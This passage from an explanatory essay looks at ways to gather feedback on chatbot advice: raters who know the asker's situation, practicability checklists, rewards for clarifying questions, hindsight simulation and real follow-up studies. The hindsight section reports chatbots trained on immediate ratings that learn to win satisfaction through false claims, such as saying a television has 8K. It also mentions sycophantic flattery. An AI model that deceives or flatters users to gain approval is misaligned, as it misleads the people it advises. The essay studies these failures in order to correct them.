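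These raters may also be hard to replace with model judges. Their ratings correlated with those of two model judges at only about 0.13, while the two judges correlated with each other at about 0.40. For helpfulness, the correlations between people and models were even lower, at 0.09 and 0.02. Some of this may be due to measurement, because the models gave nearly everything a high score and individual human ratings are noisy. The low correlations don't prove that the people were right, but a developer who used these model judges would get different ratings.

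The most direct comparison of local and distant raters used images. Hamna and colleagues cite a study by Hall and colleagues, which found that people living outside a region were more likely to accept exaggerated or stereotypical images as representative of it. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on written advice, though it would be fairly simple. Researchers could show the labourer's description and answers A and B to people who are paid in cash and to salaried raters elsewhere, then check both groups' judgements against what labourers can actually do.

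Finding such raters is a bigger barrier than paying them. Samiksha paid 20 rupees per evaluation, a small fraction of what a specialist would charge. But the organisations that know these people have little time, and the people with the tightest constraints may have the least time to rate answers. The collection of questions can still grow. *UPDESH* (2025) used Samiksha's method to gather 4,399 questions in 11 Indian languages, including some on savings and budgeting.

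One labourer's rating may also not represent the views of other labourers. A rater whose village has a reliable savings group may find answer B obviously practicable, while another who has lost money in such a group may reject it. Asking several raters in similar situations would reveal this difference, as long as nobody filters it out as noise.

### The person who asked

Users already know their own situation. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 models and rate their answers. Each opening message got up to four answers from different models, which the person scored on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The 8,011 conversations produced 68,371 scored answers, each linked to a profile of the person who scored it.

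PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so their pay came to about £15,750, or 23p per scored answer. That is far below Lambert's estimate that a human preference costs $1 to $10 or more. The tasks aren't equivalent, because PRISM's answers were short and needed no expert knowledge, but the figures suggest that asking users needn't be expensive.

PRISM provides little evidence about practicability, though. Kirk and colleagues wanted to study values and controversy, so they steered about two thirds of the conversations towards those subjects. They told the models to keep answers to 50 words, which leaves little room for advice that depends on circumstances. Participants rated qualities such as factuality, fluency and helpfulness, but not whether they could do what the answer suggested. All participants spoke English and did paid tasks online, and the sample leaned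 towards white, Western and educated people.

The design's written feedback would work well for advice. At the end of each conversation, participants wrote freely about what was good, bad or missing. A labourer could write "I don't have an account" there, which wouldn't be clear from a score of 20 out of 100.

Users are flawed raters too, since they can reward flattery, as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o showed. A narrower question, such as "Could you do this within the next month, and if not, what would stop you?", might reduce the problem, because flattery is less likely to affect the answer than a thumbs-up rating. In the UK trial, people's answers to a similar question about their intentions were a good guide to what they later did. But users can't check whether advice is medically or financially sound, and they may not notice an obstacle until they reach it.

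### Scoring practicability on its own

When raters give advice one overall score, its other qualities can make up for a step that is impossible to carry out, whoever the raters are. Some evaluations of farming advice now ask about practicability, but the wording of their questions causes problems. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), twelve crop scientists scored advice to Japanese rice growers on seven qualities, including practicality, which covered whether the suggestions were "achievable with typical farm resources, skills, and time constraints". Advice could score highly on this item and still be useless to a farmer with less money or equipment than is typical.

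*Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes a farming assistant in Ghana and includes a survey of agricultural officers on whether the assistant's pest control steps are "safe and practical for local farmers". The officers work with those farmers, so they are well placed to answer. But the survey item combines safety and practicality, so an officer who thinks a pesticide is safe but too expensive has no accurate way to respond.

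Implementation researchers have a tested scale for feasibility alone, the Feasibility of Intervention Measure. Raters say how much they agree that a practice seems implementable, possible, doable and easy to use. Weiner, Lewis and colleagues (2017) developed it, along with similar scales for acceptability and appropriateness, in *Psychometric assessment of three newly developed implementation outcome measures*.

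To test the scales, the researchers asked 326 mental health counsellors to read about a therapist considering a new treatment and rate how that therapist would see it. The story had six versions, and the ratings changed with the version. The results fitted three separate qualities. Counsellors who rated the same story again several weeks later gave fairly consistent scores, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.88 across the three scales. These results are encouraging for context-aware rating, because the counsellors were judging on someone else's behalf and could apparently distinguish what the therapist could do from what the therapist would like. But they were judging for a member of their own profession, and the story contained the facts they needed.

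Weiner and colleagues hadn't yet tested whether the scores predicted what people later did. *Implementation science protocol for a participatory, theory-informed implementation research programme* notes that the early evidence also came from high-income settings. It describes plans to translate the scales for use in sub-Saharan Africa and check with local participants that the questions made sense. Researchers have since used the feasibility scale with people in difficult circumstances. For example, *A pilot study of the online Acceptance and Commitment Therapy Guide* used it in testing a culturally adapted online psychological programme for undocumented immigrants.

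The scale has a more basic limitation for advice, which is that its four items are close to synonyms. A developer can see from a low score that something is wrong, but not which step failed. The average can also be favourable when a barrier makes the advice impossible to follow. *Challenges in measuring acceptability, appropriateness, and feasibility*, a study in a children's intensive care unit, counted any score above 3 out of 5 as favourable. Suppose a rater gives the automatic transfer 5 for possible, 4 for implementable, 3 for doable and 1 for easy to use. The average is 3.25, which counts as favourable even if the labourer has no way to open an account.

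### Listing what the advice requires

A more informative form would have raters list what each step needs, including money, time, equipment and permission, and then mark whether the asker has it. It would need a "cannot judge" option so that raters don't have to guess. This form is a proposal, and there seems to be no published test of one like it on chatbot advice. The table applies it to answer A, first with the savings question alone and then with a note that the asker is paid in cash each day and has no bank account.

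| What the automatic transfer requires | Bare question | With the note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bank account to transfer from | Cannot judge | Not met |
| A separate savings account | Cannot judge | Not met |
| Pay that reaches the account on a known day | Cannot judge | Not met |
| Money left after essential spending | Cannot judge | Cannot judge |
| A phone, a computer or time to visit a branch | Cannot judge | Cannot judge |

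If the form has only the bare question, a rater who has no idea whether the advice is practicable has to say so, whereas an ordinary preference rating would just record a vote for A.

The note settles three of the five lines. Answer A fails as things stand, but the labourer might be able to open an account. The rater should therefore add that this would take identity papers, perhaps a minimum deposit, and possibly a morning without pay, and mark all of these "cannot judge" until somebody asks. Answer B requires a little cash at the end of the day and a relative or savings group the labourer can trust. The note mentions neither, but a single question could settle both.

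Separate lines also make it easier to see how small requirements add up. Suppose a plan needs three things and 80% of askers have each one. If the three are independent, only 51% of askers have them all (0.8³). If the same people have all three, the figure is 80%. A rater who finds each step manageable could easily overlook that nearly half of askers might get stuck.

The marks are useful only if developers use them properly in training. Advisers in the food charity experiment could name the drawbacks and still recommended volunteering, so a rater could mark "not met" and still prefer A. Averaging scores for each quality wouldn't prevent this. Suppose A scores 9 for clarity, 9 for thoroughness and 1 for practicability, while B scores 6, 5 and 7. A wins with an average of 6.3 to B's 6.0. If developers instead treat the practicability scores as 10% and 70% chances that the advice can be followed,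 and multiply them by the average of the other two scores, B wins by 3.85 to 0.9.

That calculation could strengthen the preference for generic advice when raters don't know the asker's situation. Anyone can follow answer G, "put aside whatever you can", so every rater would give it full marks for practicability. If raters gave G 6 for quality and A 9, but only 40% of askers could use A, G would score 6 and A would score 3.6. Scoring practicability makes much more sense in context-aware rating.

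A list takes longer to complete than a choice, and it can miss a requirement that nobody thinks of. Checklists can also lose information that an overall judgement captures, as they did when lawyers assessed legal work. Collecting the list alongside the preference would therefore be safer than replacing the preference with it. To save time, a model could draft the list for people to correct, though raters might then accept the draft's omissions.

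Raters in a hurry can also choose "cannot judge" to avoid work, particularly if they earn the same for every item. Removing the option, as Google reportedly did with skipping, hides which items raters cannot judge. Asking raters to name the missing fact would discourage this misuse, and developers could learn from the answers what a chatbot should ask.

### Rewarding a question instead of an answer

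Ordinary preference rating makes it hard for a chatbot to learn to ask clarifying questions. If one response gives a complete savings plan and another asks "Do you have a bank account?", the question looks unhelpful. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that models answer too readily because raters judge each response without seeing how the conversation would continue.

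In this method, each rater replies to the model's clarifying question, sees its next answer, and only then judges whether the exchange produced what they wanted. A clarifying question's score is the share of raters who end up with the right answer, and a direct answer's score is the share it satisfies immediately. Ties go to the direct answer, so the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions.

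Take the earlier mix of savers, with 40% salaried workers, 35% labourers and 25% tenants with loans, and suppose each needs their own specific answer:

- Answer A, given at once, satisfies 40%.
- "Do you have a bank account?" separates the labourers from the rest. If the model then gives A to everyone who says yes, it satisfies 75%, because the tenants still get the wrong advice.
- "How are you paid, and do you have any loans?" separates all three groups and satisfies everyone.

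The second question wins because the raters' situations differ. In ordinary training, the same differences put answer G first. If every rater were a salaried worker, A and both questions would satisfy everyone, and A would win the tie.

Zhang, Knox and Choi tested this on short factual questions that people can interpret in more than one way, such as questions with the word "football". A language model played each user instead of a live rater, based on the answers human annotators had given to the same question. The table shows F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the model misses answers users expected or gives wrong ones.

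| What the model did | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answered directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asked first, before preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asked first, trained with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asked first, trained on the answers its questions led to | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Asking questions helped all three models. The ordinary reward model, which had learned from ratings of single responses, improved the questions of two models and made Llama 3's slightly worse. Training on later answers added roughly 4 to 6 points. But the reward model was an existing one trained on general chatbot answers, so some of its disadvantage may come from not having been trained on this task.

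The models were worse at deciding when to ask. When they could either ask or answer, they asked in more than half of cases, and their F1 fell to between 24 and 29. The Llama 2 version matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% expected if it had asked just as often but at random. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would presumably do much better, but a more capable model won't necessarily ask. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) noted that leading models' average HealthBench scores had doubled within a year while their context seeking remained unreliable.

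The method would be harder to apply to advice because there is no answer key. In the experiment, the simulated user received the correct answer and used it to reply to the question. Nobody can give a simulated labourer the correct savings plan, so the model would have to invent the labourer's circumstances, probably from what its training text says about labourers. It might assume, for instance, that every village has a savings group, and then approve of answer B. Samiksha's results also give reason for caution, since its model judges hardly agreed with Indian raters about what was helpful, although nobody had asked those judges to play a particular person.

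If human raters answered the chatbot's questions as themselves, the developer wouldn't need to write a profile. A rater who is paid in cash would say so when the chatbot asked, read the advice that followed, and mark which of its requirements they could meet. Raters from different situations would each judge the advice meant for them. This takes longer than a single comparison because every rater has to wait for a second answer and read it. It also still relies on raters' predictions of what they could do.

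Questions also burden users. Each one delays the advice, and some users won't know the answer, such as the interest rate on their loan. Others may have good reason not to reply. An undocumented immigrant who can't open a bank account may not want to tell a company why. The chatbot doesn't need the reason, so it could just ask whether opening an account would be difficult.

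## Can feedback be collected after the advice has been tried?

A labourer who has been to the bank knows whether answer A was practicable, while a rater can only predict this, even after listing what the answer requires. Developers could get this kind of hindsight by having a model simulate what happens after the advice is given, or by waiting and asking real people what happened.

### Simulating the result

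Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, take the first approach, which they call Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. It works like this:

1. A user consults a chatbot and makes a decision.
2. A second language model simulates the result of that decision.
3. An evaluator compares two such interactions with the simulated results in view, and picks the better one.
4. Those choices train the chatbot, just as ordinary preference ratings would.

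Ordinary RLHF skips the second step, so the evaluator has to guess how the decision will turn out, and the chatbot's own words can influence that guess. Write s for a possible state of the world and EU(s) for the user's expected benefit if s is true. Then

foresight value = the sum of b(s) × EU(s) over all s,

hindsight value = the sum of P(s) × EU(s) over all s,

where b(s) is the probability a person gives to s after the conversation, and P(s) is the probability under the simulating model. Developers can keep P(s) independent of the conversation by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

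Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. A suitable one is worth 1, an unsuitable one is worth −1, and the shopper thinks a given television is equally likely to be either. If the chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K and the shopper becomes 95% sure of it, the foresight value rises from 0 to 0.9. The hindsight value stays at −1 because the simulator has the correct specification, so a chatbot rewarded on hindsight value gains nothing from the false claim.

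Liang and colleagues tested the method in three simulated settings: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. Each user had a requirement and three options, each with a price and eight other features. The chatbot could see all the features, but the user had to ask about them. Real utility was 0 if the user chose nothing and −1 if the chosen option didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

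All the training ratings came from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, rather than from people. The model played the customers, simulated the results and made the choices, 11,000 for each setting. The table shows how a smaller model, Llama 2 7B, performed as a shopping adviser after training. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Real utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
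| Immediate, as in ordinary RLHF | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After results simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After results simulated by the adviser's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

During ordinary RLHF, satisfaction kept rising while real utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers ended up with something that didn't meet their requirement, even though they were very satisfied with the service. The pattern was the same for restaurants and courses.

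The researchers then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people in the US. Each person made one shopping decision and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who bought a product then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

| Feedback used in training | First rating | Second rating | Real utility | Regret rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
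| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After simulated results | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were practically the same, so a developer relying on them alone would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. But nobody spent their own money or took a television home. The task took about five minutes, and hindsight meant learning one fact about a product.

Liang and colleagues also checked whether their model evaluator chose as people would. In ten shopping scenarios, with 30 people judging each, it agreed with the majority every time. With only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 70%, and checking whether a television meets a requirement is much easier than judging a savings plan.

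### What the simulator would need to know

These experiments suited the method unusually well because a table listed every feature that mattered. No such table exists for the savings question, so the simulating model would have to invent the asker's circumstances. If 80% of its simulated askers have bank accounts, answer A could succeed in up to 80% of the simulations, and an evaluator who sees a simulated success has even less reason to doubt the answer.

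Keeping the simulator separate from the conversation stops a chatbot from winning approval by overselling its advice, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the chatbot and the simulator share. Using the chatbot's own model as the simulator worked nearly as well for shopping, probably because the answer could be looked up. On the savings question, that model might base both its advice and its simulation on a salaried worker.

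A description of the asker would help, but the simulator, like a human rater, might still lack information about whether the nearest bank would open an account for the labourer.

Simulated people also differ from real ones. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four models' simulated survey answers with real people's answers in two datasets. None of the models predicted individuals better than the strongest simple statistical baseline, and all exaggerated how well demographics predict attitudes. The study covered attitudes, not the obstacles people face when they try advice, but a simulated labourer could similarly be a stereotype instead of someone with a particular employer, bank branch and set of papers.

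*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated and real users of AI agents in the US, where its researchers expected the closest match. On tasks where the agents always failed with simulated users, they succeeded with about 31% of real users. On tasks where they succeeded with 60% of simulated users, they succeeded with only 39% of real users. Because simulated results can be too low or too high, developers can't correct them by discounting every simulated success.

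Simulation is more promising when the facts are measurable. *Agri-SCHOLAR* (2026) describes how researchers have used crop simulators, programs that model how a crop grows, to check farming advice written by language models. The paper's own system revises advice for each farm as the season unfolds. Farms in the same area can differ in soil, crop variety and sowing date, so advice that suits one may fail on another. A simulator given those facts can detect such failures, but it checks whether the advice is feasible for the crop, not whether the farmer can afford the fertiliser.

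Even an accurate result can hide a better option. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 one also had them. The customer bought the $950 model and it met the requirement, so the result did not show that anything was wrong. Similarly, a labourer who eventually manages to open an account might rate answer A highly without having heard of answer B. The researchers also tested a version that gave the evaluator full information, but here that would require a complete list of ways to save, which nobody can produce.

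### Asking people afterwards

With real follow-up, nobody has to invent the labourer's circumstances. The UK trial of personal advice is a simple model. Its researchers asked people two to three weeks later whether they had followed the advice.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that tries to collect feedback at a more informative moment. When someone talks to a chatbot about one of nine topics, such as travel or shopping, BITE prompts them for a rating. It then checks their Gmail for a message on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation. A booking confirmation, for example, may mean that the person has acted on travel advice. When BITE finds such a message, it shows the person the original conversation and prompts them to say whether they would now rate it differently.

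Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and 71 of them received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. Trust fell in 32 of those 71 and rose in 8. This was the only statistically significant change among five qualities (p = 0.045), and with five tests, at least one such result would turn up by chance about one time in five. Also, most of the conversations were about homework. Still, the participants' reasons for changing their ratings make sense. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, and then learned that it had been repealed.

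BITE's trigger is a serious weakness for judging practicability. A labourer whom the bank turns away gets no confirmation email, so BITE would never request feedback. The researchers acknowledge that they miss actions people take in person or abandon. Interviews and daily diaries can record some of these. In an interview, one participant described following a chatbot's recipe, needing YouTube for the confusing parts, and ending up with less food than expected. BITE had no rating for that chatbot conversation.

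Sensors can sometimes show what people did without anyone asking them. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a farming assistant that combines field sensors with a WhatsApp chatbot. In one message, it warned that soil moisture had fallen to 30% and told the farmer to water the cotton by the next evening. During a 90-day trial at two sites, the researchers recorded decisions such as postponing irrigation and correcting acidity. A moisture sensor could also show whether the farmer watered the field, but if the soil stayed dry, it couldn't show whether the pump was broken, the water cost too much or the farmer disagreed with the advice.

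Many evaluations of deployed advisers rely on user satisfaction. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* reports that 800 farmers were very willing to recommend the services, which doesn't establish that they could follow the advice. In *Bloom* (2025), a study of an exercise coach, people whose version included a language model rated the coach's advice more favourably than people whose version didn't, but both groups reported about the same increase in physical activity. The researchers didn't test these differences for statistical significance, but the ratings alone would have suggested a larger benefit from the language model than the reported activity did.

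### People who don't reply

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, routinely phones patients eight days after a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) used these calls to study AI Consult, a tool that uses an OpenAI model to check clinicians' notes and flag possible mistakes. About 61% of patients didn't respond.

That many missing replies leave a lot of room for error. Suppose 39% of the people who received answer A reply, and 60% of them say they could follow it. The true share could be anywhere from 23%, if none of the others could follow it, to 84%, if all of them could. Surveying more people doesn't narrow this range if the response rate stays the same. The people who reply may well be unusual, because someone who never got past the bank's front desk, for example, may feel there is nothing to report.

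A later trial in the same network was much better at following up with patients, losing touch with only 90 of 9,702. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report that research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and called daily if they couldn't reach someone. But the trial had excluded people who were unwilling or unable to take follow-up calls. The Kenyan business trial also screened its participants. Otis and colleagues write that 97% of entrepreneurs completed all four follow-up surveys, but everyone in the trial had already completed three surveys over three months.

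Filters like these are sensible in a trial that compares two groups. They are more of a problem in a study of who can follow advice, because people without a reliable phone or spare time are more likely both to drop out and to find the advice impracticable.

### Working out why advice failed

When someone reports that advice didn't work, the reason may have little to do with the advice. The tenant might follow a good plan and then lose the savings to an unexpected medical bill. Checking for this takes far more work than collecting thumbs-up ratings. In the Kenyan trial, two doctors independently reviewed each reported event to decide whether it counted as a treatment failure and was related to the patient's original complaint. They didn't know whether the clinician had used the tool, and a third doctor settled any disagreements they couldn't resolve by discussion.

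Even then, the trial couldn't detect a benefit. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool but was also compatible with no benefit. In the earlier study, doctors who reviewed the records found 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while patients' own reports showed no significant difference. Agweyu and colleagues note that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays might take more than 100,000 patients.

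People's behaviour can be misleading too. In the earlier study, patients who got the wrong medicine were less likely to look for care elsewhere than patients who got only appropriate medicines (7.9% compared with 12.3%). The researchers suggest that patients were responding to whether they felt they had got the medicine they needed. A reward model trained to count not seeking care elsewhere as success would have learned to favour unnecessary prescriptions.

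It should be easier to find out whether people could follow advice than whether it helped them. The person usually knows what went wrong. If a labourer says the bank asked for an identity card he didn't have, no panel of doctors is needed to explain why the advice failed. Being unable to follow advice is also much more common than dying or going to hospital, so a trial can be fairly small. If 65% of people can follow one answer and 75% can follow another, randomly giving each answer to about 330 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided they all reply.

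The third reason is that useful ratings can take a long time to collect. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings get closer to ideal ones as the evaluator sees more of the future. If each month's results count 95% as much as the previous month's, the first month carries only 5% of the total weight, and the first year 46%. A rating given after a month would therefore reflect little of how much a savings plan helped. It may be clear within days, though, whether the labourer could open an account.

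It can still be hard to tell which part of an answer was at fault. In the Kenyan trial, doctors examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert, its most serious warning. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. A single judgment of the whole answer would not separate the parts they used from the parts they ignored.

Penda's first study shows how to investigate this. The tool also ran silently for clinicians in the comparison group, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so the clinicians who could see the alerts were often not acting on them. Penda staff watched clinicians at work and found that the system often responded too slowly. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine.

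So some good advice had arrived too late to use, and nobody could have known that from reading it. After Penda sped up the tool and coached its staff, the unresolved share fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it. Clinicians could also rate the alerts, and 94.5% of ratings over the whole study were thumbs up.

### Privacy and harm

Finding out what people did can mean collecting very personal data. BITE keeps a record of visited sites, times and page titles on the user's own computer. It asks the user to share this record only when a follow-up makes it relevant, and only for the period between the conversation and the email. Most of the eight participants were comfortable with this, though three wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages. Following up on savings advice would be more sensitive. Bank records could confirm that the salaried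 worker set up the transfer, but the labourer has no such records and, as with clarifying questions, may not want to say why.

Unlike simulation, real follow-up also requires somebody to try the advice, and some of it may do harm, as it did to the weaker businesses in the Kenyan trial. Impracticable advice usually does less damage, but a wasted trip to the bank can still cost the labourer a morning's pay.

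In the clinic trial, researchers reported serious events to an independent safety board within 48 hours. The board reviewed the trial after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping it. A chatbot company that randomly gives people different answers to see which works would need similar oversight for advice about health or money. It could also compare only answers that experts already consider safe, and ask about obstacles after a few days, before people have spent much on a plan that isn't working.

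### A follow-up record

A useful record would separate four outcomes that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating combines. The table is a proposal, and no published study seems to have trained a chatbot on such records. In the table, "here" means in that person's situation.

| What the person reports | What to ask next | What the reward model should learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not try | Did you have what you needed? What put you off? | Nothing about benefit, and nothing about practicability unless the person knows what they had or lacked |
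| Could not do it | Which step stopped you, and what was missing? | That step is impracticable here; nothing about benefit |
| Did it without benefit | Which suggestions did you follow, and what happened? | Those suggestions are practicable here; weak evidence that they don't help |
| Did it and it helped | Which suggestions did you follow, and what changed? | Those suggestions are practicable here; weak evidence that they help |

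The evidence about whether the advice helped would be stronger if developers compared these people with similar people who received a different answer. Missing replies need their own label, because recording them as "did not try" would be a guess.

"Did not try" is the hardest outcome to use. If developers counted it as a failure, they would be rewarding whatever makes people willing to act, and in the UK trial people were more likely to follow advice from a chatbot that had flattered them. But leaving these people out can distort the estimate of how many people can follow the advice. Suppose 65 of 100 askers have a bank account, and 39 of them set up the transfer while the other 26 don't try. If the 35 without an account all try and fail, the estimate is 53% (39 of 74). If 20 of those 35 see that they can't do it and don't try, the estimate rises to 72% (39 of 54). The true share is 65%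 in both cases, so developers need to ask people who didn't try whether they had what they needed.

As with context-aware ratings, the reward model needs a description of the person's situation. The labourer's report then lowers the score of answer A only for people who are paid in cash. The reward model could predict separately whether someone can follow the advice and how much it would help.

Developers would never have enough records to cover every situation, but they could improve simulations with the records they have. If twenty labourers report that banks in their area asked for an identity card they didn't have, a model that simulates the next labourer's trip to the bank can include that requirement instead of making one up.
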